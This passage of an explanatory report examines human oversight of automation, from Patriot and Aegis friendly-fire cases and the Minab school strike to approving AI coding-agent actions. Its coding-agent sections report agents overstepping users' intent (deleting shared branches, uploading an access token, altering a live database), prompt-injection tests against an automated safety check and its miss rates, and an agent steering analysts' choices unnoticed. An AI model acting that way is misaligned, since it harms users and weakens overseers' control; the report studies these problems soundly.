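Colonoscopy provides some evidence on how using AI affects doctors' own performance. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The centres still performed some colonoscopies without the AI, and the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before it arrived.

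Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures. In the three months after its introduction, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 procedures done without AI. That is one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in about every 17 procedures. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age, sex and other factors.

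The doctors may have become dependent on the AI's prompts, but the study cannot establish this. It was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used the AI, so changes in the patients or the season could have contributed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, warned in Science Media Centre España's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Three months also seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have kept the ability but searched less carefully after getting used to the AI's help. The commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets another colonoscopy study, by Okumura and others, as evidence of the opposite effect.

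Even if the decline is real, patients could gain overall. In two randomised trials described by Sánchez, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma by 9 and 14 percentage points. If unaided detection fell by six points, overall detection would still rise as long as doctors used the AI in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures. This assumes that doctors who search less carefully do as well with the AI as the doctors in those trials, which nobody has established. The loss would also fall on patients examined without the AI, for example during a breakdown or at a clinic that doesn't have it.

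Schlicker and colleagues suggest that asking doctors to judge first takes longer but may help preserve their skills. This is a reasonable argument for cognitive forcing even where it does not improve today's diagnoses, but the heart-sound experiment was too short to test whether it preserves skills.

### Noticing a failure across many patients

An individual doctor can't easily notice that an AI has deteriorated, because they see patients one at a time and may not learn the true diagnosis for months, if ever. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a later study of 38,455 hospital stays, which found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that 88% of its alerts were false.

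Schlicker and colleagues therefore want hospitals and developers to share responsibility for oversight and to monitor AI systems with tools that track, for example, shifts in how common a finding is. Such a tool would have missed the failure in their own experiment, because the number of recordings the AI called abnormal hardly changed while its accuracy fell from 90% to zero. The counts, worked out from the errors they planted, were six in the first block, seven in the second, six in the third and five in the last.

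Counting how often doctors disagreed with the AI would have revealed the problem. If the doctors were right 80% of the time, disagreements would have risen from about a quarter of recordings in the first block to four-fifths in the last, which is hard to miss when a hospital combines many doctors' answers. Sánchez also proposes tracking disagreements and regularly testing how well doctors perform without AI. To count disagreements properly, a hospital needs the judgements doctors made before seeing the AI's answer, since the final answers in the heart-sound study had already moved towards the AI's. It could collect these judgements for a random sample of cases, which would take far less of the doctors' time than doing so for every patient.

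## Air defence and AI-assisted targeting

An air defence crew may have one minute to decide whether an object on the radar is an enemy missile, whereas a doctor who doubts an AI's diagnosis can usually look at the scan again. The crew may kill allied aircrew if they fire by mistake, or die themselves if they fail to fire at a real missile.

### Consent and veto

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and can shoot them down. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, a US Army psychologist, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the Army's research into how Patriot operators came to shoot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

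The modes differ most when the operator does nothing. A system that needs consent holds fire and may let a real missile through, while one that fires unless vetoed may hit an ally. The Shanghai hospital gave its pharmacists 30 seconds to use this kind of veto.

A countdown can remove much of this difference. Suppose a computer wrongly marks 100 friendly aircraft as missiles, and the crew would catch 90 of the mistakes if given five minutes but only 10 if given one. If the system fires unless they object, the shorter countdown raises the number of aircraft lost from 10 to 90. If it needs their consent, the result depends on what they do when they are unsure. A crew who always held fire when unsure would lose no aircraft but would let through any real missile they could not confirm in time. A crew who approved whenever they saw no reason to refuse would lose 90 aircraft, as in automatic mode.

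People who think a missile is heading for them have a strong reason to approve firing at it. When the countdown is short, a system that needs their consent to fire can therefore work almost like an automatic one.

Automatic firing is sometimes the better choice, and Hawley accepts it for defence against many ballistic missiles at once, when people could not keep up. But Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly and the computer is more likely to misidentify something.

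### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), reconstructed what the battery's crew saw.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. Patriot's screens show the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. The computer had classified the Tornado as a missile partly because its flight path matched the criteria for anti-radiation missiles as it began to descend towards its base. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The inquiry thought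 they should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The computer also took into account that the Tornado had not answered an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a radio query to which friendly aircraft reply in code. The battery queried the track and got no reply, which must have looked like confirmation. But the missing reply was already part of the reason for the classification, so it was not independent evidence. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit did not display.

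The battery had few other ways to find out. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the US, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and it had no wider picture of the air traffic. It also lacked the codes for a second kind of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

The crew had about one minute to decide. They were monitoring up to 50 tracks, according to FlightGlobal, and had successfully engaged a ballistic missile the day before. If they had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But their Army training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on identifying false alarms.

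*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that US Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement Patriot's default. But according to *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report by the think tank CNAS, this battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the shot and did so.

Both Hawley and Kahn et al. describe the Patriot operators' behaviour as automation bias, but the term only partly fits the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado. The definition by Jovchevski et al. requires evidence against the machine to have been within reasonable reach, and this crew had little. They might have found some by waiting or by questioning the classification. Hawley notes that the Army now teaches trainees how to query the system about its classifications, which suggests that the 2003 crew could have looked further if they had known how. But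 they followed the rules for self-defence, which were not strict enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misidentified.

### Two friendly aircraft in eleven engagements

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 friendly flights to each enemy missile.

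Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or one for every 20,500 sorties. US batteries made only 11 engagements in total, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. The gap between the rate per sortie and the rate per engagement is another example of the base-rate trap.

An operator who approved all 11 engagements would have been right nine times, but all nine were against ballistic missiles. The only target identified as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. The battery's success the day before was therefore little reason to trust the system with a different kind of target.

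The Board found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not airspace crowded with friendly aircraft. It recommended more operator control, with changes to the software, displays and training. It also found that the main IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. More operator control would not have helped the Tornado much unless the operators also had a working IFF or a better view of the air traffic.

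### An order to get ready

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any shot. They ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status.

On 2 April, Patriot showed a ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of radar interference. The tactical director, an officer at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley explains that the director only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The missile killed the pilot of a nearby US Navy F/A-18. Hawley thinks its seeker found no ballistic missile and locked on to the aircraft instead.

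Commanders had added a step that needed a person's consent, but the order that gave consent sounded like an order to prepare. A clearer prompt might well have worked here, unlike in the Hawaii missile alert. The director did not yet intend to fire, so a message warning that returning the launchers to ready would make them fire at the reported missile could have stopped the director from giving the order.

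The Air Force then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire on their own, even in self-defence. This prevented further mistakes but also removed most of the protection, since a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to get approval from another command. No more ballistic missiles came during the war, so the new rule went untested.

### Who took the blame

An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and argues that both crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

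The training record supports Hawley. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, Hawley (2007) explains that tests had shown Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but operator training did not cover this. The Army taught crews set drills and put inexperienced people in key posts, in a job that a general described as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing as saying that 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had weakened some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft.

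Hawley has a stake in this explanation because he warned Army staff in 1992 against their planned use of the automatic mode. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that the loss of the Tornado had no single cause.

US policy had long required "positive human control" of such weapons. According to Hawley, nobody had clearly defined the term, and users felt they had met the requirement even with little more than a "warm body" at the controls. An organisation can then blame that person when something goes wrong, although they had little chance of preventing it.

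*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a military puts a system into service. It therefore recommends certification before the government awards a contract. Patriot's record partly supports this argument. After 2003, the Army improved training and added oversight of firing decisions without replacing the system, but Hawley reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, especially when operators faced situations they had not trained for.

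### Organisation and interface in the Aegis system

The US Navy's Aegis system defends ships against aircraft and missiles. Kahn and colleagues compare it with Patriot to show how an organisation can encourage or discourage automation bias.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only with consent | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" |
| Fires unless someone stops it | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" |
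| Automatic identification | One mode | Three functions that crews can switch on separately or together |
| Preferred way of working | Automatic, with trust in the system | Human decisions, with several sailors identifying each track |

A 1991 Navy training manual warned that IFF equipment might not be working properly and told crews to ask other units to look at an unidentified contact. But if time was short and no correct reply came, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." Under time pressure, then, Navy crews had much the same rule as the battery that shot down the Tornado.

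The Navy emphasised human judgement, but a worse accident followed on 3 July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The system had correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them like an attacking fighter. The crew would have done better to rely on the system's data, so this was not automation bias.

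The interface made the error easier to make. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) says that the display showed the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. To work that out, sailors had to compare readings from different times, in their heads or on paper, while fighting Iranian boats. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had asked for an indicator of altitude change in the 1970s, but the developers did not include it.

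Aegis may also have given the airliner's track number to a US Navy plane that was landing elsewhere. Aegis gave no alert about the change, so a sailor who asked about the old number would have received the wrong plane's altitude. Investigators disagree about whether this happened, and the crew may instead have mistaken falling distance readings for altitude.

The official investigation mentioned the ship's captain more than 70 times but never the company that had developed Aegis. Ding argues that many such accidents begin years earlier, when developers settle on a design before the people who will use it can properly test it. The engineer's account dates from long after the accident, but government auditors had gathered evidence before it that Aegis tests were unrealistic. In those tests, crews could often guess when a simulated attack would come and from which direction.

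Kahn and colleagues make a good case that organisation matters. The Tornado battery needed a person's consent, but the Army's training made that consent almost automatic. Their comparison does not establish that organisation mattered *more* than the interface:

- The systems were not equally easy to supervise. Aegis crews could automate some tasks and keep others, while Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing.
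- The training manual appeared three years after the Vincennes accident, so its caution may have been partly a response to it.
- The accidents happened in different wars, 15 years apart, and there are too few of them to separate the effects.

The Army's training and the Patriot display also reinforced each other. The crew had learned to trust the system, and it showed them a symbol for an incoming missile. A crew trained to doubt the system might have looked for the reasons behind the symbol, but with only a minute and no link to the wider air picture, they might not have found the mistake in time.

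People can still limit the damage after a mistake. CNAS points out that operators stopped Patriot from firing again once they saw that something was wrong, whereas a fully autonomous system could have repeated the Tornado error many times. People can also use knowledge that a machine lacks. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov received a computer warning of five American nuclear missiles. He judged that a real first strike would involve more than five, and correctly reported a malfunction. The Patriot crew had no comparable reason to think that a single missile was implausible.

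### Maven and the school in Minab

An air defence crew has to act before an incoming missile arrives, whereas commanders planning to strike a building have more control over how much time staff get to check the target.

The US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the US strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). On the first day of the war, a strike hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the US airstrike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children, according to Kalinin's *Провал разведки и технологий* (2026).

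The Pentagon began investigating the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reported in September that the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility. By then, US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had tightened its targeting procedures and was using AI more to verify intelligence.

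Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from unnamed officials. Officials involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that outdated intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Newsweek adds that people had ignored warnings, according to press reports citing US officials. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account, but its headline is overstated, since the Pentagon has published no such finding and the officials named several causes. Kalinin's report also relies on Bloomberg, so it is not independent confirmation.

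Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. David Petraeus, a retired US general, believes a human made the final decision about the school.

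This may well be true, but a human also made the final decision about the Tornado. What the reviewer could see and how long they had matter more. If they checked Maven's mistaken recommendation against the same old images Maven had used, it would have looked correct, much as the missing IFF reply seemed to confirm that the Tornado was a missile. If a recent image or a warning was available and they did not look at it, the case would be much closer to automation bias. Bad data could also explain the strike without any software fault, although the designers would still have had to decide whether to display an image's age prominently.

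Central Command's plan to verify more intelligence with AI should help if the AI compares a target with newer or different evidence, but not if it only rechecks the old file.

### How many decisions a person can review

An approval is nominal if the reviewer approves a target without making a check that could have changed the decision. If such a check takes *m* minutes, one reviewer can make at most 60/*m* checks an hour. If the reviewer approves targets faster than that, some of the approvals must be nominal, however conscientious the reviewer is.

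A thousand targets in 24 hours is about 42 an hour, or one every 86 seconds. The table applies this rate to different numbers of reviewers. It assumes that the reviewers checked every target during those 24 hours, divided the work equally and needed ten minutes for a useful check, such as comparing the site with a recent image. The assumptions and reviewer numbers are illustrative and do not come from the military.

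| Reviewers working at any one time | Decisions per person per hour | Time for each | Largest share that could get a ten-minute check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 1.4 minutes | 14% |
| 3 | 14 | 4.3 minutes | 43% |
| 7 | 6 | 10 minutes | 100% |
| 20 | 2 | 29 minutes | 100% |

On these assumptions, anyone making more than six decisions an hour would be reviewing some of them in name only. Seven reviewers working without breaks would be just enough. If the rules required a second opinion, each target would need two of them. The result depends heavily on how long a useful check takes. Erfan writes that Maven did work that used to take analysts hours. If a proper check took two hours, the military would have needed about 83 people working at all times.

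Human oversight depends on more than the number of decisions per hour. Patriot crews made very few firing decisions during the war, but the crew that shot down the Tornado still had too little time for a useful check. Having enough time does not guarantee a good check either. In the Berlin life-support experiments, some students opened every reading they needed and still missed what was wrong.

The military may also have chosen and reviewed many of the targets before the war, in which case reviewers could have had far longer than the table suggests. But the earlier they did the work, the more likely some of the information was out of date by the time of the strike. One remedy would be for each approval to expire after a set time unless someone confirmed the target with a new image. If staff were too busy to check, the default would be not to strike.

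## Approving the actions of AI coding agents

A reviewer who faces too many decisions an hour will approve some without properly checking them. Programmers who work with AI coding agents may face dozens or hundreds of approval decisions a day.

A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a software task in many steps, using tools to read and edit files and run commands. A programmer might ask it to fix a login page and leave it to work out how. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which 31% of developers used agents in 2025 and 59% did in April 2026, although the second survey was smaller.

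Some commands do damage that is hard to undo. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists incidents from the company's own use of its agent. The agent deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Each time, it was working on the user's task but went further than the user intended.

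Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to stop by default before running a command or changing a file. Its permission prompt shows the command and lets the user approve it, reject it or choose "don't ask again".

A user can see a command without knowing what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request.

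Reviewing the finished code does not make up for approving an agent's actions without close review, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the code. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than others. Knowing the dangers may do little to make people careful, but heavy users probably also hear about more incidents, and a survey cannot separate these two explanations.

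### What approval rates can show

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many people click through prompts by reflex.

A high approval rate alone does not show that users are failing to judge requests carefully, because nearly all the requests may be harmless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a careful user might reject every dangerous request and 3% of the harmless ones, perhaps because they would rather do something another way. That user approves 96.9% of requests. A user who cannot tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, and rejects 3% of everything, approves 97%. An ordinary log of approvals would not be enough to tell these users apart.

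The comparison with plans is suggestive, but the two decisions differ in other ways besides how carefully people make them. A plan is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, and rejecting it usually leads to a better plan. Some of the 39% will be people refining an idea rather than catching a mistake.

Users' settings are better evidence that they find the prompts a burden. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any script in a language such as Python, which is almost as permissive. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell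 commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off.

Once a user has allowed an agent to run every Python script, they no longer see requests to run one. This removes more oversight than clicking through a hundred requests, when they might still notice one that looks wrong. The permission may also outlast the mood in which they granted it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since people may be tired of being asked.

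### One dangerous command for each of 1,053 testers

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers, recruited through a research company, to do a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command that they should have refused. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did nothing.

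Anthropic then ran the same commands through auto mode, which replaces most prompts with an automated check by an AI model. The model reads the user's messages and the commands the agent tries to run, but not the agent's explanations, which could sway it towards a bad decision. A quick first stage errs towards blocking, and a slower second stage rechecks whatever the first flagged. When the check blocks a command, the agent usually tries a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software returns to manual approval.

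The testers stopped 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while the check stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how often only one of them was right, which is enough to calculate the rest of the table.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's blocking rate stayed flat. The experiments on habituation to computer warnings would predict this decline.

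The check's false alarms matter too, because blocking every command would have scored 100% in this experiment. In an earlier test on 10,000 real actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff, the check blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones.

### What a person adds to the check

If either the tester or the check could stop a command, 943 of the 1,053 would have been stopped, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than with the tester alone and 0.6 points more than with the check alone, and the 0.6-point gain requires someone to answer every prompt.

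The testers added so little partly because they and the check tended to miss the same commands, some of which were apparently hard for both to recognise. Testers caught 15% of the commands that the check also caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' misses had been unrelated to the check's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that got past the check, instead of six.

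The result also depends on whether a person can overrule the check. If someone could, and treated each blocked command as these testers treated their prompts, 800 of the 937 blocked commands would still run. People might take more care over a prompt they seldom see, especially if it looked different from a routine one and gave the reason for the block, but the experiment did not test this.

A person may contribute more when the safety of an action depends on what the user meant. In Anthropic's earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping. In most of the misses examined by the company, the check had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the check treated this as consent to overwrite the shared history of the code. *Do User-Authored Permission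 Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites separate tests in which automated permission systems missed some oversteps when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous.

Only the user knows for certain what they meant. Anthropic's testers could hardly use this advantage, because they were not working on their own projects and the danger of the planted commands was clear from the commands themselves. The 0.6 points may therefore understate what an attentive developer would add on their own project. But that knowledge helps only if the developer reads the prompt, and few testers seem to have been reading by the fiftieth one.

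There are other reasons to be cautious about the 13.6% figure. Anthropic designed the study and sells the product that performed better. Nothing the testers owned was at risk, and a paid tester who wants to finish may reasonably assume that no harm can be done in a test environment, although knowing they were being evaluated should have made testers more careful. The decline over a session is also hard to interpret, because testers who reached 50 prompts may have been faster clickers from the start or may have been doing different work. These problems are unlikely to reverse a gap as large as the one between 13.6% and 89%, but they make it unwise to quote 13.6% as the rate at which developers catch dangerous commands at work.

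Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. It had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different tasks. The percentages also exclude unflagged sessions. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for minor problems, their rate of serious harm would look lower even if serious harm was equally common across all sessions in both modes.

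Anthropic also asked outside companies to test the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, ran synthetic attacks against it, and the share of attacks the check missed fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to turn the agent against its user with instructions hidden in the material it read, and none succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode.

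### Automated review becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. Users who had already chosen another default kept it, though some received a prompt asking if they wanted to switch. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's main argument for auto mode was safety. It compared auto mode with how people actually answer prompts, which is the right comparison for most users. A quarter of sessions had no prompts to answer anyway. The company also wanted agents to work for hours without stopping. Among its business customers, people who used auto mode proposed about 25% more code changes, although the keenest adopters may already have been more productive. Anthropic also gains commercially, since an agent that can work through the night is worth more to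 its customers.

The change is a case of normalisation. Users first got round the prompts one by one, with rules and switches that the software treated as exceptions, including a switch called "dangerously skip permissions". Working without prompts then became so common that the company built a safer version of it and made that the standard. Gusto, one of the customers the company describes, adopted auto mode because its engineers were so tired of the prompts that they were switching off the checks entirely.

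The shift at NASA before the Challenger accident was gradual, whereas Anthropic compared the alternatives and announced the new rule publicly. The risk of normalisation is greater later, because someone who starts using Claude Code next year may never see a routine prompt and so have no reason to wonder what the check lets through.

Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that the check is better than asking people to approve actions all day. Willison points out, however, that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results. Willison had earlier predicted "a challenger disaster for coding agents security" in 2026, and would rather run agents where they cannot reach any data or tools that could do harm.

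Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions during high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that a business runs on. Its engineers had earlier written that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of such systems. The advice is sound, but users must recognise a high-stakes change beforehand and switch modes, and most people leave a default alone. Auto mode lets an organisation add rules that block certain actions whatever the user says, which makes oversight less dependent on users' memory.

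### Approving plans, and adopting the agent's choices

If people push back on plans more than on commands, asking them only about plans may seem better. This would suit how people already work with agents. Anthropic's economic research on Claude Code found that people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. A developer would read one plan per task instead of a hundred commands, and the plan would cover things the developer understands and cares about.

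But approving a plan is a weak check on the actions that follow, since the agent may have to improvise when a step fails. In one case that Anthropic's check caught, the agent had failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public website instead, a step that no sensible plan would have included. Although people reject many plans, they don't necessarily make the important choices themselves.

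Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this with 50 professional analysts. Each spent about an hour working with Claude Code to estimate how much an advisory programme had helped the members of a fictional farming cooperative, then had to recommend either expanding or ending the programme.

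*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the four choices the analysts faced, each with two defensible answers. For example, they had to decide whether to measure crop yield per hectare or yield for the money spent, and whether to count every farm equally or give more weight to those that produced more. For each choice, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for that answer and had instructions to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that it had been told to take a side.

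Analysts chose the agent's answer 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position in 77% of the decisions. In 39%, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When the agent disagreed with a position the analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time.

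The coin flip for the final recommendation had a smaller effect (17 percentage points) that was not statistically significant. However, in an analysis that Herdağdelen and colleagues had not planned in advance, the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An analyst could therefore reach a conclusion independently but base it on an analysis that the agent had largely shaped.

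None of this fits the usual definition of automation bias, because neither answer was wrong. An analyst with no preference loses little by taking a well-argued suggestion, and changing one's mind after hearing a good argument is not irrational. But a coin flip determined which good argument the analyst heard. The agent seldom explained why a competent colleague might choose the other answer, and few analysts seem to have thought of those reasons themselves.

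The agent's influence was also hard to see afterwards. When the analysts explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. A manager reading these explanations would have taken them for independent judgement, and an ordinary review would have found no mistakes.

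Unlike an ordinary agent, the agent in this study had instructions to take a side. The data were synthetic, there was only one task, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Nearly a third had no more than two years of experience in analysis. The researchers also registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 people had started. These are reasons to doubt that the figure would be 86% elsewhere, but the design alone is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

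Even without instructions, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs. If many analysts use the same agent, their studies may agree because the agent tends to make the same choices, and readers could mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that an agent could present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's own view first. Asking first is a form of cognitive forcing, which had mixed results in the medical experiments. It may suit choices like these better, because the right answer depends partly on the analyst's own priorities.

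### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that the design of agents itself causes much of this. A person who uses an agent has to do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. For each request, they have to judge the action as an expert would, remember what the agent has already done and foresee what might go wrong. The information they need is spread over plans, logs and tool settings, and it arrives faster than they can read it.

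People cope by approving quickly and out of habit. As the agent takes over more of the work, they also get less practice at the thinking needed to catch its errors. Mitchell and colleagues sum this up as "oversight degrades the overseer". The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 about the "ironies of automation". She argued that as a machine becomes more capable, its operator becomes less prepared for its rare failures.

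Developers often use people's approvals and ratings to train AI systems. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, the system may learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careful review even less likely.

These steps are not equally well supported. The decline in attention within a session fits both Anthropic's experiment and the research on warnings. The evidence for a lasting loss of skill comes mostly from other kinds of work and from people's own reports. Mitchell and colleagues present the training loop as a possibility, and do not show that it has happened to any agent. It is plausible, though, because some systems already learn from people's approvals. Hedwig, described by Salerno and colleagues, uses developers' decisions to learn when an agent should stop and ask. If developers made some of those decisions while tired, Hedwig could learn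 to ask less often than they would want when rested.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions that the person has to authorise as they happen. Usage records give the objection some support. Wu and colleagues cite an analysis of millions of Claude Code sessions in which experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. These users may have started approving less and watching more, though watching would not stop a single command that deletes a database in a second.

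They answer the objection that AI systems will become trustworthy enough to need no overseer by saying that nobody has demonstrated this yet. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough.

### Asking less and asking better

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes both to agents and to the organisations that use them. Some would slow people down at important moments, for instance by asking them to record their own view first or to say what would change their mind. An agent could also finish a unit of work before presenting all its changes, so that the user can judge them as a whole. This would help with code, but the review would come too late to stop a command from deleting something.

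Organisations could schedule breaks, rotate staff between tasks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also assign approval to someone who does not benefit from getting the action through quickly. That is difficult with coding agents, because the overseer is nearly always the person waiting for the result.

The most useful proposal may be the "canary", a known error planted to see if the overseer catches it. Anthropic's swapped prompt was in effect a canary. A company could use canaries to learn whether its own staff catch errors, which approval rates cannot show. Telling staff immediately when they miss one might also teach them to look, as an early failure did for the Berlin students. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results against employees.

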